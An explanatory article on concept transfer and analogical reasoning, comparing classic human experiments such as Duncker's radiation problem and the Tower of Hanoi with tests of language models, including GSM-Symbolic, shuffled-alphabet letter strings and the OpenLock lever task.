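# Concept transfer in language models and the ARC benchmarks that test it

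## What concept transfer is and how it is measured

Concept transfer means using a rule or relation that solved one problem to solve another with the same structure. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, mostly under the name of analogical problem solving. Researchers now test for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models have repeatedly solved one problem and then failed another that differed only in names, numbers or layout. ARC, a family of grid puzzles and games, exists largely to test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a little evidence and use it on a new case. Newer models have changed the results quickly, so scores are hard to interpret without the model's name and the date.

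Suppose a recipe for four people needs 300 grams of rice, and a cook wants to know how much six people need. Suppose also that a printer prints 300 pages in four minutes, and someone wants to know how many it prints in six. Both answers are 450, and both can be found by working out the amount for one person or one minute and multiplying by six. If someone solves the rice problem and then tries the printer problem, the first is the source problem and the second is the target problem. Rice, people, pages and minutes are surface features, which a writer can change without changing how the problem is solved. The structure is the set of relations between a problem's parts that determines its solution, in this case that one quantity is proportional to another.

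Problems can also look alike but differ in structure. If rice for four takes twelve minutes to boil, how long does rice for six take? The wording resembles the recipe problem, but the answer is still about twelve minutes. A solver who goes by the wording will say eighteen.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner built this distinction into a theory in 1983. Her structure-mapping theory separates likeness between objects from likeness between relations (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*). A planet and an electron have little in common as objects, but a planet orbits the sun and an electron, in the textbook picture, orbits a nucleus. Gentner calls this an analogy because the relations match but the objects do not. When the objects match but the relations do not, as in the two rice problems, she calls the likeness mere appearance. When both match,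 the likeness is literal. These categories are matters of degree. Her theory also favours carrying over connected relations, such as one event causing another, rather than isolated facts.

Cognitive scientists usually divide the use of an analogy into about four steps. The solver first encodes the source by storing a representation of the problem and its solution. When given the target problem, the solver retrieves the source from memory, maps one problem onto the other (guests onto minutes, grams onto pages), and applies the old solution with the new items in the old roles. Christensen and Schunn (2005) describe a three-phase version of this sequence as the canonical model. Petersen and colleagues count five processes, including abstraction, in which the solver derives a general rule from particular cases. They note that the processes can overlap and affect one another.

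A wrong answer on the target doesn't show which step failed. Surface features affect retrieval more than the other steps. In the human studies that Petersen and colleagues review, surface similarity affects which earlier problems people recall, even though people prefer shared relations when they judge an analogy. Novick and Holyoak (1991) note that researchers often study retrieval by telling some solvers, but not others, that earlier material may help. A solver who succeeds only with this hint could map and apply the earlier material but needed help retrieving it.

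### How often people fail

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak ran the best-known experiments of this kind. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), their target problem was a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays because surgery is impossible. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of it, both after prompting.

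The source was a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines but a small group would not, so he splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to converge on the fortress. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, and the army to the rays.

In Experiment I, the students had the story in front of them and were told to try to use it. All ten proposed the converging rays, three of them after a further prompt from the experimenter, while none of ten students without a story did. Experiment II used written booklets so that no experimenter could steer anyone. It also added a second story with the same fortress, roads and dispersal of troops, but in which the general has to stage a parade that impresses a dictator. Of the students who read the original fortress story, 76%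 gave a full or partial version of the converging-rays solution, compared with 49% of those who read the parade story. Separate groups of students had rated the two stories as about equally suggestive of that solution, so the gap probably came from the mismatch between the problems rather than from a weaker clue.

Experiment IV tested whether people would think of the story on their own. Twenty-seven students memorised three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, for what they thought was a recall test, and then tried the radiation problem. Twelve of them got one extra sentence of instructions, saying that one of the stories might give a hint. The table compares both groups' results with those of students who had no story. The comparison is rough because the students without a story took part in other experiments with different procedures.

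| What the students had | Experiment | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | I | 0 of 10 |
| No story | II | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Story memorised, no hint | IV | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Story memorised, plus hint | IV | 11 of 12 (92%) |

The 20% figure overstates how many students noticed the analogy unaided. Two of the three successful students without a hint gave partial solutions and said they had not considered the stories, so perhaps one in fifteen noticed it. Poor memory cannot explain this, because the two groups recalled the story equally well. Nearly all the loss came at retrieval, when students had to think of the story while working on the problem.

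The size of that loss depends on the setting. In Experiment V, Gick and Holyoak dropped the two irrelevant stories, and 41% of the 17 students who had first read the fortress story found the solution without a hint. Another 35% found it after a hint, and 24% never did. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later replicated the advantage of the hint. Needham and Begg (1991) describe work in which people who read two analogous stories transferred the idea unprompted, and a follow-up by Spencer and Weisberg in which the effect did not appear. In the follow-up, a different experimenter handed out the target problem, in a different ink and typeface. If those changes explain the missing effect, surface features include much outside the problem itself.

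People also carry over solutions that do not fit. In one story in Experiment I, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Although the tumour problem rules out an operation, 80% of the students who read this story suggested cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, compared with 43% of the other students.

Psychologists can keep a problem's structure fixed more strictly with the Tower of Hanoi than with stories. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a stack and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared it with disguised versions that have the same positions and legal moves. In the Monster Move version, three monsters pass globes to one another, so the monsters stand for pegs and the globes for disks. In the Monster Change version, the monsters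 keep their globes and change the globes' sizes, so each monster stands for a disk and the size of its globe stands for the peg the disk is on.

In their 1985 experiments, summarised in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991), the hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs. *Why are Situations Hard* (Lewis, 1992) gives average times from this line of work: under two minutes for the disks, 14 minutes for Monster Move and half an hour for Monster Change.

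Kotovsky and Kushmerick explain the gap by the load on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. To check a move in Monster Move, the player may have to compare globes in two places. In Monster Change, the player must also imagine a globe at a new size before comparing it with another. People therefore spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they knew the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished in a quick run that was almost identical in every version. Lewis adds that disks make some of the checking unnecessary, because anyone can see a large disk sitting on a small one, while nothing about a globe shows that its change of size was illegal. Changing only the characters may not make a puzzle harder. James Greeno, and later Robin Jeffries and colleagues, replaced the missionaries and cannibals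 in another river-crossing puzzle with creatures such as elves and men, and solution times did not measurably change.

Solution times measure difficulty rather than transfer. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) tested transfer directly by giving Change problems to people trained on a Move problem. The training gave them no advantage on the first trial, but a benefit grew gradually and was clear by the third.

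People are still an imperfect standard for judging machines. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found similar patterns of error in people and 46 language models.

### Where a model's solved problem is

A person draws on the memory of a problem they solved earlier, while a language model may have encountered the source problem in its training, in the prompt, or in its own earlier work on the same task. What transfer requires of the model depends on where it encountered the problem.

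Training uses a huge body of text to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Petersen and colleagues treat that text as the model's counterpart to human memory. A tester who changes the names or a rule in a famous puzzle is relying on the original having been in that text. The prompt doesn't point to the original, so the model is like the students who got no hint. Testers can rarely check the training data, so they usually infer that the model has learned the original if it can solve it.

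An example in the prompt removes most of the need for retrieval. In the ARC grid puzzles, the solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) also puts an example in the prompt, in the form of a story. In one problem, a teacher hears that the principal has raised his own salary and has no money for the staff, and she sets fire to his office in revenge. The model then reads two stories about a sailor and his captain. In one, the captain announces a holiday for himself alone and the angry sailor blows up the captain's cabin. In the other, the sailor attacks the cabin out of impatience and the captain announces his holiday afterwards. The two stories have nearly the same characters and events, but only the first has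 the same chain of causes as the teacher's story.

On 18 such problems, people chose correctly 84.7% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 82.3%, and the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models in the test 85.4%. Both models are from 2024. A much cruder method chose correctly on 78% of the problems. Inani and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then picked the sailor story whose numbers were closer to the teacher story's. No step matched one character's role to another's. The method's margins were thin, and the numbers may carry some trace of the order of events. Still, a near-human score is weak evidence of mapping when a general measure of similarity scores almost as high.

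The source can also be the model's own earlier work. In a game with several levels, or a long programming job, a model may discover a rule for itself and need it again much later. The harness, the software that decides what a model sees, remembers and may use, also determines whether a record of the discovery is still in view. In a human equivalent, Gick and Holyoak's Experiment III, students had to solve the general's problem for themselves. Of 45 students, 22 thought of splitting the army, and 9 of those 22 (41%) went on to find the converging-rays solution, compared with 76% of people who had read the finished story. Ten of the 22 had solutions that differed from the story's: they did not clearly have the groups attack simultaneously, or had them regroup near the fortress first, which rays cannot do. Four of those ten still solved the radiation problem, about the same share as among the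 other twelve, so Gick and Holyoak found no effect of these flaws. They left open the possibility that the students' solutions, often written cryptically, were less complete than the story's and that this lowered the rate.

Many recent systems, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are reasoning models, language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Because the model continues from this working, it can restate a target in plainer terms, or try an approach and drop it. Inani and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale in models without this training. GPT-4o's score rose to 88.5% and the larger Llama's to 91.5% when the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories. Scores from before reasoning models spread in late 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what current systems do.

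### Putting a number on transfer

Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs of problems, each a source and a target with the same structure. A model solves 160 of the sources and 140 of the targets, and it solves both problems in 120 of the pairs.

| | Target solved | Target failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source solved | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Source failed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The simplest measure is the raw drop in accuracy, from 80% on the sources to 70% on the targets, or 10 points. This understates the problem, because the 20 targets that the model solved after failing their sources offset half of the 40 that it failed after solving theirs. The relevant pairs for transfer are the 160 whose source the model solved, and it solved the targets of 120 of them, or 75%.

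Even perfect transfer might not give 100%, though, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and may fail a problem they solved before. If the tester gives the model its 160 solved sources again and it solves 152 of them, the repeat rate is 95%, which is the fair baseline for the model's 75%. The shortfall is then 20 points. Random error would account for about 8 of the 40 failures, leaving 32 to explain.

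Random error is the easiest confound to handle because repeated runs reveal it. Inani and colleagues ran every story problem 100 times on each model. They also put the correct story first in half of the runs, because Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell had found that GPT-4 scored 89% when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second.

Harder targets are a bigger problem. The monsters and globes show that a disguise can make a problem many times harder without changing its structure, so some of the 32 failures may come from problems that would have been hard in any order. When the source is an example in the prompt, the tester can swap the two problems in half of the pairs. The result can still depend on which problem comes first, because Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, among others, found that practice on a hard version helps with an easy one more than the reverse. When the source is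 a famous puzzle from the training data, swapping is impossible, but the tester can give the same problems to people and see whether they also find the targets harder.

The opposite mistake is to credit transfer for every solved target. A model or person may solve the target without using the source, and in the table the model solved half of the targets whose sources it had failed. Gick and Holyoak used a control group to account for this. Without a story, 8% of students found the converging rays, compared with 76% of those who had one, so the story explains most of the successes. A tester can do the same with a language model by removing the example from the prompt. When the source is in the training data, this is impractical because it would require training a second model without that one problem. Tests of that kind therefore tend to report how far a model falls short on the target, and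 seldom how much the source helped.

Comparing students by whether they solved the source problem also introduces a bias. In Experiment III, 41% of the students who had split the army solved the radiation problem, against 13% of those who had not. Gick and Holyoak acknowledge that some of the gap may arise because better problem solvers do better on both problems. They still argue that the students' own solutions helped, partly because most of the students who solved both problems said so afterwards.

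Contamination, the presence of test problems or close relatives of them in a model's training data, is the hardest confound to rule out. A model may reproduce a source's answer from memory without having any method that it could apply to the target. Suppose that the model in the example had recalled 30 of the 160 source answers and failed all 30 matching targets. It would then have solved 130 sources without recall, and 120 of their targets, a transfer rate of 92%. Nearly all of the 20-point shortfall would reflect recall of the sources rather than a failure to transfer. Repeating the sources would not reveal this, because a model tends to give the same memorised answer every time. Contamination of the targets makes transfer look better than it is.

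Duncker's problem has been in print in English since 1945, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so any large collection of text probably contains both with their solutions. Gick and Holyoak asked their students whether they already knew the solution and discarded the data of those who did, one in Experiment II and one in Experiment III. Asking a language model what was in its training data is unreliable, so testers instead write new problems, keep their test sets private, or compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends.

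## Familiar problems with changed names, numbers or rules

Researchers have run many variant tests, which change a familiar problem's surface features or one of its rules and compare scores on the original and changed versions. Renaming a character changes neither the method nor the difficulty. Replacing 8 with 137 keeps the method but makes the arithmetic harder, and a new rule requires the solver to learn something while working on the problem. Much of the argument over variant tests has been about which kind of change the testers made.

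### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string puzzle, a b c d might become a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. The expected answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 did well on these puzzles and on three other kinds of analogy problem.

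GPT-3 might have been repeating patterns from its training text, which is full of the ordinary alphabet. *Response* (2023), a critique of the result, therefore began each puzzle with a made-up alphabet. Here is one puzzle in both alphabets.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the letters | a b c d e f g h i j k l m … | x y l k w b f z t n j r q … |
| Example | a b c d becomes a b c e | x y l k becomes x y l w |
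| Question | i j k l becomes? | t n j r becomes? |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

Each letter on the right has the same place in its alphabet as its counterpart on the left, so the two puzzles have the same structure. The critics also widened the step from one letter to two in some puzzles, so that a b c d might become a b c f. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both did worse when a puzzle combined the shuffled alphabet with the wider step. On a similar task, Lewis and Mitchell also found lower scores than with the standard alphabet.

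Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the altered puzzles test counting, because moving two places along an unfamiliar alphabet requires working out exactly where a letter stands in the list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find the letters' positions, it solved the puzzles at roughly the level of the human participants. Without code it did significantly worse than people, as the critics had found.

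So GPT-4 could work out the relation between the strings but had trouble carrying it out, which the human research would class as a failure of application rather than of mapping. Webb and colleagues' reply is weaker for puzzles with a step of one, where the solver only has to find a letter in a printed list and read off the next. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and on one made of symbols. As a control, each model also had to name the neighbour of a given letter in the new alphabet. If a model passes that check and still fails the puzzle, it isn't failing because it can't read the list. However, the check covers only single steps, and the reply concerned wider ones.

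Shuffling the alphabet changes only the surface of a problem for a solver who has never learned an alphabet, but for anyone else it also overrides a well-practised order, much as the monsters and globes made the Tower of Hanoi harder without changing its moves. The wider step changes the rule. Other researchers have changed Python's rules in the same way, by numbering list items from one instead of zero. All the models in the letter-string dispute date from 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models could write out each letter's position while working.

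### School maths with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple applied the variant test to arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations, and turned 100 of its test questions into templates. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, which the solver must find (14). The template replaces the names and numbers with blanks. Each blank has a range of permitted values, and extra conditions ensure, for example, that the answer is a whole number. The team filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 new questions, or 50 sets that each mirror the original 100.

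The tests covered 25 models, most of them small open models. Four came from OpenAI, including the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Every prompt contained eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step working. When only the names changed, scores varied from set to set but stayed close to the score on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores further, and changing both lowered them most. The table gives the percentage correct for five of the models.

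| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The added conditions make the problem longer rather than disguise it. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, with a lower rate after ten minutes. The harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the steep fall in small models' scores as a sign that the models match patterns from training instead of reasoning. They also trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It improved slightly on new problems of that kind and got worse on problems with two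 extra conditions. The o1-preview model, however, did about as well with two extra conditions as with none, so even in 2024 the steep fall did not occur in every model.

When names and numbers change, the drop in accuracy is small enough that luck could explain much of it. Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 of the original 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93% for its true accuracy. Its 82.1% on the new sets lies inside that range. By this reasoning, the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new questions, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better.

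Even that count is doubtful, because two of the scores look like copying errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score on the new questions, 74.6%, for Llama3-8b and for the version of it trained to follow instructions, although the two scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse, shares its score with a sibling model in the same way. The ICLR Blogposts analysis also compared seven models at a time, one from each family. These comparisons are weak evidence of a general drop, since chance would produce a difference this consistent about one time in 21 among the largest models of each family and about one time in 13 among the smallest.

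Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for nearly all the models they checked because their test treated the score on the original hundred questions as exact. They have since conceded that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, though they don't accept those assumptions.

Harder arithmetic may explain another part of the drop. In the toy problem, the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, but the original values were 62 and 14, so the template can't generate the original question. The ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how often two models add numbers of various lengths correctly and used this to estimate their chance of getting all three sums in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges around the original values. That 4.5-point gap is most of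 the 5.9 points the model lost overall. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. The estimates cover a single template.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. They also reran 20 of the open models and analysed the answers with a method that allows each template its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant effect, more than in the earlier reanalysis. When they allowed for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight.

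They then varied the format of the solved examples in the prompt to find the cause of the remaining drops. The drop for the small model phi-2 remained when the examples were in reworded English, but disappeared when phi-2 wrote its solution as Python code and the computer did the arithmetic. Like GPT-4 on the letter strings, phi-2 had the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. For two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. They tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or newer than the 2024 study. With 100 original problems, an effect that is no longer statistically significant may still exist but be too small to detect.

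### The sentence that should not matter

By far the largest accuracy drops in the Apple study came from adding an irrelevant statement. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are small. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Sampling error cannot explain results like these, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found a significant drop for all 25 models.

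Examples in the prompt did little to help the models in the main comparison. Mirzadeh and colleagues asked the models a question containing an irrelevant sentence, after showing them eight solved versions of the same question with different numbers and no irrelevant sentence. Each example showed exactly the steps the model needed, yet the scores stayed within the normal variation. Some weaker models improved a good deal, but the team did not explain why.

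The extra sentence is a surface change if a sensible reader would ignore it, and for some of the problems it is arguable whether one would. One problem asks what a shopper should pay now, "assuming that" prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. o1-preview wrongly took 10% off, but the mistake is understandable because people who set maths problems seldom mention a percentage for no reason.

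*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation in March 2026. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant sentences, so the rerun used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write new sentences for 945 problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify them as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 as irrelevant. One sentence it excluded changed three of a basketball player's shots from three points to two, which could change his total. One it classified as irrelevant mentioned a bulk discount for buying 50 or more of an item, in a problem about a smaller purchase.

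On the unsorted questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy much as the 2024 models had. On the 117 accepted questions, they lost between zero and two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no drop. The essay presents this as a sign that the 2024 finding no longer describes current models, but the drop also vanished for GPT-4o, which was tested in the snapshot that was current when the Apple paper came out. The cause is therefore the choice of questions rather than progress since then.

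A language model did the sorting, so it may have kept the sentences that language models find easy to dismiss. Claude Opus also sorted the questions and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed only modestly on which to keep. The drop was indistinguishable from zero on both selections, which supports the essay. Still, neither selection is the original set, and a strict audit would probably keep the kiwi problem.

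### Reworded exam questions and relabelled graphs

A tester can avoid the trouble with arithmetic by rewording a question without changing its content. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy M and Karmakar took 100 questions on history, law, computer science, maths, biology and ethics from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question. One was a paraphrase, and the other used an indirect reference, which describes a person or thing through something associated with it. For example, a question about Napoleon might mention the general who lost at Waterloo. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

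| Model | Original | Reworded | Indirect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Average accuracy fell seven points, from 61.5% to 54.5%, but Qwen and Llama lost about 15 points each and GPT-4o lost none. Some of this difference may come from an error in the figures. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% on the original questions, not 61.5%. If the subjects had equal numbers of questions and the other four models' scores are right, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini must have averaged about 69% on the originals, not the 56% the table implies. Their average loss would then be about 15 points, the same as Qwen's and Llama's, and the average loss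 for all six models would be 11.5 points.

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the six, scored barely better than guessing among four options. In another experiment in the paper, the models had to fill in a missing word in 513 exam questions. R1 got none right, while the other five got between 50% and 62%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual form of memorisation. A fault in how the test extracted answers from R1's output would explain both results more simply, and in that case R1's small drop is not meaningful.

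The indirect reference adds a step, since the solver has to identify Napoleon before answering the original question. That step would lower people's scores too, but no people took this test. Plain rewording is the fairer comparison, and it lowered scores by 5.1 points on average, according to the published figures. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the losses to contamination. They note that scores fell furthest in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and that both belong to areas where a web search had found many of the exam's questions with their answers. But that search covered only nine questions per subject, and the comparison for ethics relies on philosophy and moral disputes, which are separate subjects in the exam.

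A tester can change a graph's labels without changing its structure. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and can be written as a list of joined pairs. The pairs 0–1, 0–3, 1–2 and 2–3 describe a square. If points 1 and 2 swap names, the list becomes 0–2, 0–3, 1–2 and 1–3, which describes the same square. Mathematicians call two such graphs isomorphic. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) made 400 random graphs with 5 to 20 points, shuffled the labels of each, and asked three models whether the original and the copy were the same graph.

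GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B recognised between 0% and 39.2% of the copies, depending on the model, the instructions and how the graph was written down. Gemini recognised almost none, even with a prompt explaining that labels are arbitrary. On 400 pairs of graphs that really were different, the same models were right at least 91.5% of the time. These included pairs that a solver can't tell apart by counting the points, the lines or the lines at each point.

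A model that always answered "different" would get the second result entirely right and the first entirely wrong, and Gemini came close to this. To separate this habit from trouble with relabelling, the team needed to show the models two identical lists, which they acknowledge they didn't do. They also asked for a verdict without asking for any working, and the detailed version of the prompt forbade anything else. Comparing two graphs of 20 points usually means trying out which point matches which, and few people could do that at a glance. So although the relabelling left the structure unchanged, the experiment mostly measured snap judgements, and it tested no model in a reasoning mode.

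### Close variants on the newest models

The most recent large test differs in that its original questions were new as well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 short questions in 136 families, each with one starting question and three variants. In one family, the starting question shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. One variant shows a neon sign and asks about the third letter, and another asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase. More than half of the families include pictures, and the rest are text only.

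The Google team wrote the questions to be easy for people and hard for models. It kept a starting question only if at least one of five leading models from spring 2026 failed it at least once in four tries, and a variant only if at least one model in a slightly larger panel did. Four people then tried each starting question without tools, and the team dropped the question's whole family if fewer than three of them solved it. An audit removed another 115 families, some because a variant had strayed from the original task.

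Each model answered every question six times. The team used these answers to calculate each model's chance of being right on a single try, four times in a row on one question, and four times in a row on all four questions in a family, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the family measure. The table includes two models from the previous generation for comparison.

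| Model | One try | Same question, four times | Whole family, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2 | 81.9 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 47.3 |

Most of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row, not from trouble with variants. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that because they tended to repeat their mistakes on the same few questions.

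Kelly and colleagues found little difference between the starting questions and their variants, which is the more telling comparison for transfer. Among the twelve best models, the probability of answering correctly four times in a row differed by at most 4.5 points between the two. The starting question was the hardest of its family about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. When a model failed in a family, it usually failed on just one question and got the other three right every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

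A model that lacked the method for a family of questions should fail several of them. When models from competing companies fail only the same single question, this suggests that something in that question is hard for models to make out. This fits the errors, 73% of which came from misreading a picture, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%, but raised its score on maths and symbol tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%.

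The human baseline for these scores is incomplete because nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. On the starting questions that made it into the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time on a single try. This was below the five best models, even though the team had already removed the questions that people found hard. If people's errors were random, they would get four such questions in a row right about 68% of the time, so the models' 86% doesn't show that they are less consistent than people.

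The drop from changed names and numbers has therefore shrunk, and on school maths it was already close to zero for GPT-4o in 2024. Newer models are also more consistent across close variants. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored far below their successors, although neither was on the panels that shaped the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* provides almost no evidence of how the newest models handle a change to a problem they have memorised, because its starting questions were new. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle despite a change to a key condition, or accepted a false premise. These were roughly 440 of nearly 59,000 responses from 18 models, but few of the questions were altered riddles, so the figure doesn't measure how often models get such riddles wrong.

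## The OpenLock experiment: reusing a causal structure in a new room

In the OpenLock task, the tester supplies both the source problem and the target, so there is no need to assume that the model learned the source in training, as there is when testers alter a famous puzzle. Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) designed the task in *Human Causal Transfer* to compare people with a program that learns by trial and error. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave it to four language models and compared their results with the 2018 human data.

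### Seven levers and a door

The player has to open a locked door in a virtual room with seven levers. Four levers work the lock and the other three never move. (Xiang and colleagues' text counts three working levers, but the solutions they list use four.) Each attempt allows three actions, two on levers and one on the door, and then the room resets. The door opens only if the player pushes the right two levers in the right order. Three pairs work, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all. The player can see which levers move and how many solutions remain, but has to work out how one lever affects another.

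The four working levers are labeled A, B, C and D here. In a common-cause room, only A moves at the start. Pushing A frees B, C and D, and pushing any one of those then unlocks the door. In a common-effect room, A, B and C move at the start and pushing any one of them frees D, but only D unlocks the door. The everyday examples in the table come from Xiang and colleagues.

| Structure | Solutions | Everyday example |
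|---|---|---|
| Common cause: one lever enables several | A then B, A then C, A then D | A failed power strip cuts off a lamp, a laptop and a television |
| Common effect: several levers feed one | A then D, B then D, C then D | A fingerprint, a face or a passcode unlocks the same phone |

The next room has the same causal structure, but the levers are in different positions. The lower-left lever might start every solution in one room and be stuck in the next. Xiang and colleagues say the levers' colours and labels can change too.

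In the 2018 study, 240 students played in six groups of 40. Two groups played five rooms with four working levers, all with the same structure. The other four groups practised in six simpler rooms, each with three working levers and two solutions, and then played one room with four working levers. For half of these students, the last room had the structure they had practised. For the other half, it had a different one. Students who had practised the last room's structure needed fewer attempts there, whichever structure it had. Both halves had equal practice with the game, so this comparison isolates what people gained from knowing the structure.

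The program did badly. It had 300 attempts per room and went through the practice rooms 100 times, but Edmonds and colleagues found no sign that it had learned anything it could reuse. In *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019), Edmonds, Ma and colleagues later tested other trial-and-error algorithms, and practice in the simpler rooms made them do worse in every case but one. The researchers also calculated that an ideal player needs at most four attempts in a four-lever room, one to identify the roles of all the levers and one for each solution.

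### Finding the solutions in a single room

Xiang and colleagues first tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 with no earlier room to draw on. They ran the models about 30 times on each structure and described the levers and the result of every action in text. People had found all three solutions 65% of the time, after an average of 20.66 attempts. Gemini found them every time, averaging 9.08 attempts. Claude averaged 15.74 and GPT-5.2 15.77, both significantly fewer than people. DeepSeek's average of 19.35 was not significantly different from people's, but it solved more of the rooms than they did (about 97% with a common cause and 86% with a common effect).

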